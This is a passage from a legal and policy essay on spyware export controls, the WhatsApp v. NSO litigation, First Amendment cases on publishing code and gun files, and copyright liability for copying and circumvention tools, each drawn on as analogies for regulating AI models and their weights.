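An exporter needs a licence if the national authority says that such a product may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a purpose, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

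The American exception, ACE, depends on the customer's country and on whether the system's owner has agreed, while the EU rule depends on what the customer will do to people. The EU rule better fits the original concern about dissidents, and it can cover a new product before anyone has written a technical description of it. But it depends on what the authority or the exporter knows about the customer, and an exporter gains little by investigating a lucrative one. An entry on a control list applies whether or not anyone has investigated the customer.

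Updating the shared Wassenaar lists has also become harder. Changes need consensus, and CSIS reports that Russia has obstructed them more since it invaded Ukraine. CSIS also reports that the lists did not cover AI systems that find security vulnerabilities.

### Measures against named firms and government buyers

Israel, home of the best-known spyware vendors, does not belong to Wassenaar and licenses exports under its own law. The United States therefore also acted against individual companies. In November 2021 BIS put two Israeli firms, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List, as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported. Anyone sending a listed company items subject to US export rules needs a licence, and BIS refuses applications by default.

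The Entity List restricts what a vendor can buy. An Israeli firm that depends on American servers or software must find other suppliers, but it can still sell spyware to a foreign government if its product falls outside US jurisdiction. Entries last until officials remove them. The US government also imposed financial sanctions on another vendor, Intellexa, and visa restrictions on people involved in spreading spyware, according to *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses* (Villegas Bravo, 2025).

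In March 2023, President Biden signed an executive order to limit demand for commercial spyware. It bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. The order does not ban all commercial spyware. In 2025, Villegas Bravo of the privacy group EPIC criticised the Department of Homeland Security for using Graphite, spyware made by Paragon.

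Other governments have mostly made voluntary commitments. By May 2025 more than 22 had signed a joint statement against the misuse of commercial spyware. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring states, companies and campaigners together, and in 2025 it produced a non-binding code of practice for states. The EU's export regulation is binding, though Villegas Bravo overlooks it when she calls the United States the only country to have taken binding steps. She is right that the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware had led to little action by then.

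### WhatsApp's case against NSO

Meta's messaging company WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO's Pegasus spyware can record a phone's screen, listen to calls and switch on the microphone and camera. NSO installed it by calling targets' phones from WhatsApp accounts it had set up. The calls carried malicious code through WhatsApp's servers, and the targets did not have to do anything for the attack to work.

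When WhatsApp sued NSO, the company claimed the immunity of the foreign states it worked for. The Ninth Circuit rejected this claim in November 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found that NSO had violated federal and California anti-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. She held NSO liable for its own access to servers in California, so WhatsApp did not have to rely on secondary liability, which holds a supplier responsible for a customer's wrongdoing.

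In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, more than 376 times the compensation according to Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Shrinks $167 Million Punitive Award in WhatsApp Case*. In October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive award to about $4 million, roughly nine times the compensation. Chapman (2025) reported for the news agency AFP that she ruled NSO's conduct was not "particularly egregious" enough to support the jury's figure. But she found that the conduct was continuing and caused irreparable harm, and she permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users.

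NSO has appealed against the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages. The two sides were still filing written arguments in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. A Meta investigator had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that the company associated with NSO, but WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, for fear of helping spyware makers avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton refused the request for lack of "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking* (Dreid, 2026) reports another obstacle, which was that the injunction stopped NSO from making new accounts but did not clearly ban the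 use of existing ones.

Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because continuing risked exposing security information. Individual victims have the further problem that they do not own the servers the attack passed through. A federal judge dismissed a suit by Salvadoran journalists who said NSO's spyware had infected their iPhones, because they had not adequately alleged any wrongdoing by NSO in California (Lyskawa, 2026, *Judge Axes Salvadoran Journalists' NSO Spying Suit*).

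### Did the vendors move, shrink or carry on?

NSO had told the court that an injunction could "force NSO out of business", according to SC Media's *Court cuts NSO Group's damages to Meta by 97%*. The claim had some basis, since Pegasus relies on flaws in widely used software such as WhatsApp, as The Record's *Judge bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp users with spyware* explains. But a company has good reason to exaggerate the harm from an order it is trying to prevent.

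Neither the Entity List nor the injunction ended the use of Pegasus. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (2026) reports that Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, found signs of Pegasus dating from December 2025 and January 2026 on the activist's phone. The attack came through Apple's iMessage, which Hamilton's injunction did not cover. One infection is little evidence of how NSO's sales have changed.

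The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024. Its article *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) says that vendors systematically set up foreign subsidiaries to avoid export controls. Its example is QuaDream, an Israeli firm that used a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after controls restricted it at home. The article does not count how many firms did this, and companies also open foreign offices for tax reasons or to be near customers. Still, QuaDream's case suggests that the Israeli controls were strict enough to be worth avoiding.

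The Wassenaar list probably did the least against the best-known vendors, because their home country was not a member and some members enforced the controls loosely. The Entity List could cut NSO off from American suppliers immediately and without a trial, so it may have done the company more damage than a $4 million award. The listing's effect is hard to separate from the effects of lawsuits and scandals in the same years. WhatsApp's suit has the clearest results, a finding of liability and a court order, but they protect only one company's service. Apple's engineers may have done as much to protect ordinary users. Citizen Lab believes that an April 2025 update had already closed the flaw used against the Serbian activist, and the investigation began because Apple had warned the activist of an attack.

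When a government blacklists a spyware company, the founders and staff can start again under another name. The Atlantic Council therefore wants regulators to track the people, investors and resellers behind each vendor, and it has proposed similar checks on the customers of AI companies.

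## Publishing dangerous designs, and whether code is speech

Export controls on encryption and spyware mostly restricted products that companies wanted to sell, but governments have also tried to stop people from publishing dangerous designs. In the United States, publishers usually argue that such restrictions violate the First Amendment, so courts have had to decide when a technical file counts as speech. The same question arises when the government wants to restrict the release of an AI model.

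### A bomb article and a flu paper

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In March, Judge Robert Warren in Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the article. He thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but he feared that it could help a medium-sized country build the bomb faster. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, says the article supposedly contained a recipe for the bomb, and calls this the only case in which a court squarely addressed information that is "born secret" in this way.

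The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The order had stopped one magazine from publishing the article, but anyone else could still consult the public sources. No appeals court ruled on whether the order was constitutional.

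The Dutch government applied export law to a scientific paper. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, wanted to publish a paper on how H5N1 bird flu spreads between mammals in the American journal *Science*. An American advisory board asked him to leave out details, then changed its mind in March 2012. Dutch officials told him that he needed a licence under the EU's dual-use regulation to send the manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received the licence in April, and *Science* published the full paper in June.

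Erasmus MC then argued in court that Fouchier had never needed permission, because the regulation exempts basic scientific research. A district court disagreed in 2013. In 2015, three years after the information became public, an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

### Printed gun files under federal law

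Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In May 2013 it posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company that ten sets of files, including the Liberator's, might be technical data under the ITAR, the export rules for weapons. Posting such data online without approval could be an illegal export. The department asked the company to take the files down and request a ruling on each set.

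The company complied, but people had reportedly already downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. The department took about two years to answer the requests and did so only after the company sued.

In 2015 the trial judge refused to suspend the rules while the case went on. Mark and Scher list this among the decisions that upheld restrictions on code for guns, which overstates it, since the ruling was only preliminary. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld his decision by two votes to one. The majority compared the harm each side would suffer if it lost this preliminary ruling but eventually won the case. The company would have had to wait to publish, but the government would find the files permanently online. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech.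 Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the department was censoring lawful speech through a prior restraint.

In a June 2018 settlement, the State Department agreed to let the company publish the files while the government moved most non-military firearms off the munitions list, and it paid nearly $40,000 towards the company's legal costs. Washington and several other states sued. On 31 July, the day before the company planned to reopen its download site, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle suspended the permission. He cancelled the permission in November 2019 because the department had not given Congress the required notice or properly explained its change of position. His ruling rested on these procedural failures, so it did not decide the speech question either.

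In January 2020 the government issued rules that transferred regulation of many firearms, and the related files, to the Commerce Department. The rules included the exception that keeps print-ready gun files under control even after publication. Lasnik blocked the transfer of the files as well. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted his order, ruling that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision, and Commerce took over regulation of the files.

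Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, written on the company's behalf, say that millions of downloads followed its releases in 2012–2013 and 2018. That figure covers everything the company published, including diagrams and legal information, so it does not show how many people obtained a working gun design or printed one. Still, it leaves little doubt that the federal government had lost control of the files.

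### New Jersey's law and the ruling of 2026

The dispute continued after the federal settlement (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). New Jersey's attorney general threatened the company with legal action in July 2018, and in November the state passed a criminal law. It bans distributing digital instructions to anyone in New Jersey who lacks a manufacturer's licence if the instructions "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a firearm or its parts (quoted by Judge Krause in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). A publisher can break the law from anywhere, even if the server is in Texas or overseas (Edwards, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, 2026).

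The company took its files offline after the attorney general's letter and, from August to November, sold them by post on USB drives and memory cards. In 2020 it resumed online distribution with encrypted transfers and a screening procedure. It turns away people abroad and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The state could not recall copies already distributed, but it changed the conduct of a publisher it could identify and prosecute.

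The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law. Federal courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for several years over which should hear the case. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of the case.

Krause, writing for the court, found that the complaint did not identify which files the law restricted. Some of the files it listed were plain text about federal firearms law, and New Jersey had not banned those. The complaint also did not explain what the design files communicate or how people use them, beyond claiming that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add details. Krause therefore did not decide whether the gun files are speech. She did reject the argument that the words "may be used"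 are too vague, because a jury can determine whether a file can program a printer.

Commentators drew very different conclusions from the ruling. The title of the New York Law Journal's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) claims more than the court decided. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) objects that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. That is partly fair, but the plaintiffs had turned down the chance to fix those problems. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, because the court accepted that the First Amendment covers some code.

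The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear it. The attorney general had waived her right to respond, but in September the Court told her to file an answer by 26 October. Edwards notes that a single justice can prompt such a request, so it gives little indication of whether the Court will hear the case.

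### How courts review restrictions on code

A court first asks whether the First Amendment applies to the restricted activity. Krause calls this question coverage and separates it from protection, because the government may restrict even covered speech if it has a good enough reason. Coverage is hard to settle for code because code can both express an idea to a reader and make a machine do something.

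In *Junger*, one of the encryption cases, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code and compared code to a musical score. Krause rejected the comparison because composers and musicians always use scores for expression, while some code only makes a machine perform a task. She borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's example that nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank, even though doing so may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery.

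Under Krause's test, anyone claiming First Amendment protection for code must show that the restricted use of it communicates ideas. Courts have to consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. In the Sixth Circuit, the government must justify restricting the publication of source code even if the publisher offers no such evidence. A person posting the same program could therefore face different tests in Philadelphia and Cleveland.

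If the First Amendment covers the code, the level of scrutiny depends on whether the rule is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule restricts speech because of its subject or viewpoint. Mark and Scher give the example of a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements. Content-based rules face strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule, such as a ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m., faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the rule be substantially related to an important interest. Courts have often treated rules about what code does as content-neutral, including in a 2001 case over software that unlocks DVDs.

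Courts are most suspicious of restrictions that apply before publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher write that, under that case, a court can block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They cite the Court's unsigned opinion, but the phrase comes from Justice Stewart's concurring opinion. The Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. The exact standard is therefore less settled than they suggest, though any version of it would be hard to meet.

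A licensing scheme is also a prior restraint, but courts can accept one if it limits the officials who run it. The main safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, and later decisions. In Mark and Scher's summary, a valid scheme needs:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a licence;
- prompt decisions;
- access to a court;
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

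The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* objected to encryption licensing because it lacked safeguards of this kind. Mark and Scher go too far when they add that a content-neutral scheme does not need them. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which they cite, the Supreme Court excused a city's park permits from the *Freedman* procedures but still required adequate standards and effective court review. An agency that licensed AI models would need both, whether or not the *Freedman* procedures applied.

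### Software that gives orders

*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Anthony Vartuli's company advertised that users would make money if they followed the program's signals without second-guessing them. The commission sued over misleading advertising and the company's failure to register as a commodity trading advisor. Mark and Scher wrongly describe the case as one about broker-dealers and stock advice.

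The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not excuse the company from registering. Its program, Recurrence, produced words, but the company had sold it to people who were supposed to obey those words mechanically. The court thought it made no difference that a person, rather than a circuit, carried out the program's commands. The ruling depended on how the company sold the program, so a researcher who published the same code for others to study would have had a stronger First Amendment claim.

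Krause cites similar reasoning about navigation charts. Courts have treated these charts as products, even though they convey information, because pilots rely on them much as they rely on a compass. Readers' lives may also depend on the information in a book about mushrooms, but a court treated such a book as pure thought and expression. An AI model can produce text of both kinds, sometimes in one conversation.

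### Training code and model weights

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running models, but not the weights. People write the algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher admit that a company's private code has a weaker claim to protection than an academic's, because Bernstein had developed and discussed his program as a scholar.

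The argument that code is speech is strongest when the code is published. An engineer who posts training code alongside a paper is explaining a method to other engineers, whereas a company that runs the same code in its data centre is only instructing machines. A free-speech challenge to a legal limit on large training runs would therefore be weaker than a challenge to a ban on publishing the code, even if both rules concerned the same program.

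Mark and Scher argue that nobody uses the billions of numbers in a model's weights to express ideas to another person, and that researchers largely can't explain how those numbers produce the model's behaviour. They compare weights to machine-readable object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. Krause points out that the panel left this question open because it had no evidence about expressive uses of object code. She also notes that the Second Circuit has presumed that the First Amendment covers object code when one programmer sends it to another. The comparison therefore supports Mark and Scher's argument less than they think.

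Under Krause's test, whether model weights count as speech would probably depend on how they are used. A company that ships weights inside an app so that customers can run it would have a weak case, because the weights' purpose is almost entirely functional. Researchers who release weights so that colleagues can check a published finding would have a better case, because the file is part of a scientific exchange. But they would have to prove that it is, and a court could still decide that the paper expresses their ideas and the weights are only functional.

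In a Supreme Court petition for Defense Distributed, law professor Josh Blackman and Flores argue for a rule that would help publishers of model weights. They want courts to apply the First Amendment to communicative code without further proof, and to consider the code's function only when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. They say that the gun files do not run by themselves and are "mere information stores", because a user needs other software, a printer, materials and judgement to make anything. Weights also do nothing until someone loads them into a program. The petition is a client's brief about guns and does not discuss AI. Even if the Supreme Court adopted its rule, a publisher would still have to persuade a court that weights are "communicative".

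Despite their conclusion about weights, Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to draft rules as if courts will give AI models a high level of protection.

### Model outputs

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the text that people create with language models, because the user means to say something and uses the model to help say it. They concede that a user controls a model far less than a painter controls a brush, but doubt that this would make the result any less the user's speech. They add that readers have rights too, citing law professor Eugene Volokh's point that the Supreme Court has protected access to foreign propaganda because Americans have a right to receive it. They see no precedent for treating the model itself as a speaker with rights.

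Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston whom they cite, disagrees with them about the user. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he argues that when a model answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer built a system that can produce almost any statement, including many that no one at the company has thought of or would endorse. The answer isn't the user's speech either, just as a human expert's reply wouldn't be the speech of the person who asked. He accepts that laws on outputs can still burden people's rights to listen or to speak, but he thinks courts should apply a less demanding test in many cases.

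Salib's argument is persuasive when a user asks for facts or instructions. It is weaker when someone asks a model to turn her notes into a letter to a newspaper, then corrects and signs the draft. She has adopted the words, so a ban on the letter would restrict her speech even though the model wrote the first draft. A court could therefore rule differently on different outputs of the same model.

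*Vartuli* matters most when a model acts as an agent. Mark and Scher note that a person may read a model's text, or a program may convert it into an action such as a web search. A command sent to another program with no human in between, to transfer money or change a file, resembles the signals from Recurrence. The government could probably regulate such commands without facing a serious speech claim, even when they are ordinary English sentences.

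### Licensing a model's release

Mark and Scher consider a system in which developers need approval before they publish weights or offer hosted access. They think that if the First Amendment applies, courts would treat this system as a licensing scheme and look for the safeguards usually required of one. They expect a secrecy regime for AI research to fare worse, since it could require court orders like the one against *The Progressive*. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI that would satisfy the strict test for such orders.

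Much would depend on what the approval tests measure. Testing whether a model seeks power or deceives its operators looks like a rule about conduct, but testing whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon concerns the content of its answers. Mark and Scher accept that such instructions would still be speech. Opponents could also argue that mandatory tests change what models say on other subjects, and Mark and Scher concede that safety training can worsen a model's political bias.

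Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that a content-based rule could survive a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher argue that open release of a dangerous model would likewise strengthen such groups. But the law in *Holder* covered only support given to the groups or coordinated with them, and the Court stressed that it did not restrict independent speech. A developer who posts weights for everyone is closer to an independent speaker. The precedent fits better when a provider knowingly sells hosted access to a designated organisation.

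The Fifth Circuit's 2016 reasoning favours the government more on open weights than on hosted models, at least early in a lawsuit. If a judge suspended a ban on publishing weights and the government later won, copies would remain in circulation. With a hosted model, the judge could allow access during the case and end that access if the government won, although this would not undo any harm users had caused in the meantime.

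## Copying technology and circumvention tools in copyright law

Copyright owners can sue people who illegally copy songs or films, but suing a few of them does little to stop copying when millions do it at home. Owners have also tried to hold the suppliers of copying tools liable for what users do. American courts have kept this secondary liability narrow. A company may sell a tool that many customers misuse, as long as the tool also has lawful uses and the company does not encourage the misuse. In 1998 Congress added a much stricter rule for tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works. Supplying such a tool can be illegal even if the customer only wants to do something lawful with the work.

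### The video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a machine for recording television programmes at home. They sought damages from Sony, but nothing from the viewers who made the recordings. They also wanted a court order that would either stop sales of the Betamax or make Sony alter it so that it could not record copyrighted programmes.

The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed a rule from patent law. Someone who knowingly sells a part made specially for infringing a patent is liable, but someone who sells an ordinary article with other substantial uses is not. Without that exception, a patent holder could control the sale of goods the patent does not cover. Stevens saw the same danger in copyright. The two studios owned well under a tenth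 of what was on television, and a ruling in their favour would have let them decide whether anyone could buy a video recorder.

Under the US Supreme Court's test in Sony v. Universal (1984), a seller of copying equipment is not liable if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The test is easy to pass because it depends on what the product can do, and lawful uses need not outnumber unlawful ones. The Court declined to say how much lawful use is enough, because the Betamax video recorder clearly met the test through time-shifting, which meant recording a programme to watch it once at a later hour. In the studios' own survey, three quarters of owners used their machines this way at least half the time.

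Some copyright owners did not object to home recording, including the major sports leagues and Fred Rogers, who called it a real service to the more than three million families his children's programme reached each day. Even when the owner objected, the Court treated recording a programme to watch later as fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

Sony knew in a general way that some customers would infringe, but Justice Stevens found no precedent in copyright law for holding a seller liable on that basis. He also noted that Sony's only contact with Betamax users came at the sale. After that, Sony could not see what an owner recorded or take the machine back, whereas companies that supply software over the internet can often monitor how it is used or withdraw access.

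### Napster's index

Napster, launched in 1999, let people swap music files over the internet. The files stayed on users' computers, but Napster's servers kept the index of who had which song. The company could therefore delete an entry or close an account even after a user had installed the program.

The record companies sued Napster, and in February 2001 the Ninth Circuit largely upheld a preliminary injunction against it in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). The court found Napster probably liable on two grounds.

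The first was contributory liability, which at the time covered anyone who knew of an infringement and encouraged or assisted it. The court accepted that Napster's system had lawful uses and that, under *Sony*, a judge could not infer knowledge of infringement from the design alone. But the record companies had shown that Napster knew about particular infringing files. The University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services* quotes the rule that an operator is liable if he "learns of specific infringing material available on his system" and does not remove it.

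The second ground was vicarious liability, which applies to someone who profits from an infringement and could stop it but doesn't, whether or not they know about it. Napster had reserved the right to close accounts, and its future income depended on the users the songs attracted.

The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to split the burden of identifying infringing songs between Napster and the record companies, and she issued a modified order in March 2001, according to the *Summary of the Ninth Circuit's Decision*. Napster could not block the identified songs reliably enough and went offline that July.

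### Three kinds of evidence against Grokster

Seltzer recounts in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* that programmers quickly wrote new file-sharing software with no central index, and she asks whether this was a guilty act or sensible management of legal risk. Two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away programs that sent each search directly from one user's computer to others. Neither the searches nor the files passed through the companies' servers, so neither company knew who was copying what at the time. The Ninth Circuit ruled in their favour for that reason, and for a few years a company could reduce its legal risk by building a system it could not supervise.

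In *MGM v. Grokster* (June 2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Souter explained that *Sony* only stopped courts from presuming a bad purpose from the product itself. If other evidence shows that purpose, the product's lawful uses are no defence. Under this rule, known as inducement, anyone who distributes a device to promote its use to infringe copyright, "as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps", is liable for the resulting infringements.

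Souter drew attention to three kinds of evidence.

- **The customers they sought.** Both companies went after Napster's users, who were about to lose their source of free music. StreamCast advertised to them directly. Grokster hid codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it.
- **The absence of filters.** Neither company tried to develop tools to reduce infringement. StreamCast even blocked the internet addresses of organisations that it suspected of monitoring its network.
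- **The source of their income.** Both sold advertising that appeared while people used the software. More use brought in more money, and most of the use was infringing.

The first kind of evidence mattered most, because a court could not find a company liable merely for failing to filter, and advertising income would not have been enough on its own. StreamCast's internal documents made the case easier. Its chief technology officer wanted the publicity that lawsuits would bring, and had said, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued".

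The justices did not settle whether the software would have passed the *Sony* test without this evidence. A statistician hired by the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on Grokster's network were copyrighted. Justice Ginsburg and two colleagues thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal. Justice Breyer and two others thought it was enough, because the lawful share was about as large as the share of authorised recording in *Sony*.

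When the case returned to the lower court, the judge found StreamCast liable. In 2010 a federal judge in New York found that the company behind LimeWire, a similar program, had also induced infringement, and ordered it to shut the service down. But Grokster and StreamCast were unusually careless. A company with the same software, but with neutral advertising and a lawyer reviewing its emails, would have been much harder to sue.

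### Cox and liability for knowledge

A copyright owner who could not prove inducement could still try to prove that the defendant knew of the infringement. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes several versions of this claim used by the federal appeals courts. In New York, someone who knew of infringing activity and "materially contribute[d]" to it was liable. In the Ninth Circuit, an operator could be liable if it failed to take simple measures to prevent further infringement.

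Record companies, including Sony's own music business, used this approach against Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. A firm they hired tracked illegal song-sharing and sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, each naming the internet address involved. Cox sent warnings, suspended accounts, and considered cutting a subscriber off after thirteen notices. In that period it ended only 32 subscriptions for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox replied that its warnings had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. In 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or nearly $100,000 a work.

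The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and threw out the finding of contributory liability on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). All nine justices agreed on the result. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. An owner can prove that intent in only two ways:

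- the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*; or
- the provider tailored the service to infringement, which means that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. It sold internet access, and its warnings discouraged piracy, though half-heartedly. Thomas wrote that a provider is not contributorily liable merely because it knows about infringement and does too little to stop it.

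Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was far too narrow. She read *Sony* and *Grokster* as allowing other kinds of liability, in particular for aiding and abetting. Under the majority's rule, she pointed out, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for piracy, and not be liable. She also thought the ruling made a 1998 law pointless. That law protects internet providers from secondary liability if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers, but after the ruling they no longer need this protection for merely providing access. Thomas answered that the law only created a defence and did not make anyone liable.

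Sotomayor would have let a court infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, could be liable even without wanting the shooting. Cox lacked that kind of knowledge because an infringement notice identified only an internet connection. The infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

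A company's knowledge of infringement now matters much less in these cases. It can support other evidence that the company encouraged infringement, but the majority's wording leaves little room for a claim that the company knew of infringement and did nothing. Law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes more cautiously that the Court "seemingly" rejected the test of knowledge plus material contribution. The contributory half of *Napster* relied on a test of this kind, so its authority is now doubtful, although Thomas did not discuss the case.

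The *Cox* ruling does not affect *Napster*'s holding on vicarious liability. The Fourth Circuit had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability because Cox did not profit directly from the infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that the ruling will probably affect other suits against internet providers, including one against Verizon for as much as $2.6 billion.

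### The ban on circumvention tools

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects the technical locks that copyright owners put on their works, such as encryption on a film disc. It bans circumventing a lock that controls access to a work, and separately bans making, importing, offering to the public or providing tools for doing so. A similar ban covers tools that defeat copy protection.

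A tool falls under the ban if it meets any one of three tests.

- **Design.** Its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent.
- **Limited other purpose.** It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention.
- **Marketing.** The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for circumvention.

The marketing test resembles inducement, but the other two apply even to a supplier who behaves carefully. They also give less weight to lawful uses than *Sony* does. A program with a substantial lawful use, which would protect its maker from secondary liability, can still be illegal if its maker designed it mainly to break a lock. The copyright owner also does not have to show that any customer infringed.

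The leading case is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS and licensed the keys to makers of approved players. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online worked out how to decrypt the discs and wrote a program, DeCSS, to do it. Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS on the magazine's website, and eight studios sued him.

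DeCSS failed the design test because it was written to decrypt CSS. Johansen said he wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux, for which no licensed player existed. Judge Lewis Kaplan held that this motive made no difference, because the program still decrypted the discs without the studios' permission. DeCSS would also have failed the second test, since it had no other function. The marketing test matters more for products with several functions. A seller who advertised an ordinary video converter as a way to crack protected discs could break the law even if the converter passed the other two tests.

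Kaplan also rejected a defence based on *Sony*. Congress had passed section 1201 fourteen years after that decision, and the new law could forbid a product that *Sony* would have protected. He ordered Corley to remove the program and to stop knowingly linking to other sites that offered it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the order in November 2001. It also rejected Corley's free-speech defence, reasoning that the law targeted what the code did.

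### Why fair use does not protect the supplier

A film lecturer who wants to show her students twenty seconds of a DVD may have a good fair-use defence for copying the clip. But section 1201 treats breaking the DVD's lock as a separate act, and fair use is a defence only to the copying. The person who gave her the program that breaks the lock is in an even weaker position. The studio can accuse that person of supplying a forbidden tool even if the lecturer infringed no copyright, because the violation is complete once the tool is supplied.

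Corley argued that banning circumvention tools would destroy fair use for encrypted works. The Second Circuit answered that fair use has never guaranteed anyone a copy in the best format or by the easiest method. A lecturer, for example, could point a camera at the screen. This answer is adequate for a short clip, but much less convincing for someone who needs the exact file, such as a researcher checking software for faults.

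Some courts have read the section less strictly. The Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent cases, held in a 2004 dispute over garage door remote controls that a copyright owner must show a reasonable link between the circumvention and infringement. In 2010, the Ninth Circuit refused to require such a link in a case about software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically. A toolmaker's risk therefore depends partly on where the copyright owner sues.

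### Exemptions for acts but not for tools

Congress foresaw that the ban would sometimes block lawful uses, so every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt users of certain kinds of works, on the advice of the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban is harming lawful uses or probably will in the next three years. Each exemption expires unless the Librarian renews it. Past exemptions have covered short film clips for teaching, software locks on phones and vehicles, and good-faith security research.

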